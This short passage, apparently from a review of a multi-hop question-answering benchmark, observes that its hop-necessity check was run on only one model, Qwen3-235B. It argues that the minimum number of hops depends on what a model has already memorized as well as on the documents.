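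The necessity check also applies to only one model, Qwen3-235B. A model that has memorized whom Nicole Cornes married needs one fewer hop, and Song and colleagues give credit for combining search and memory in this way. The minimum number of hops for a question therefore depends on what the model has already learned as well as on the documents.
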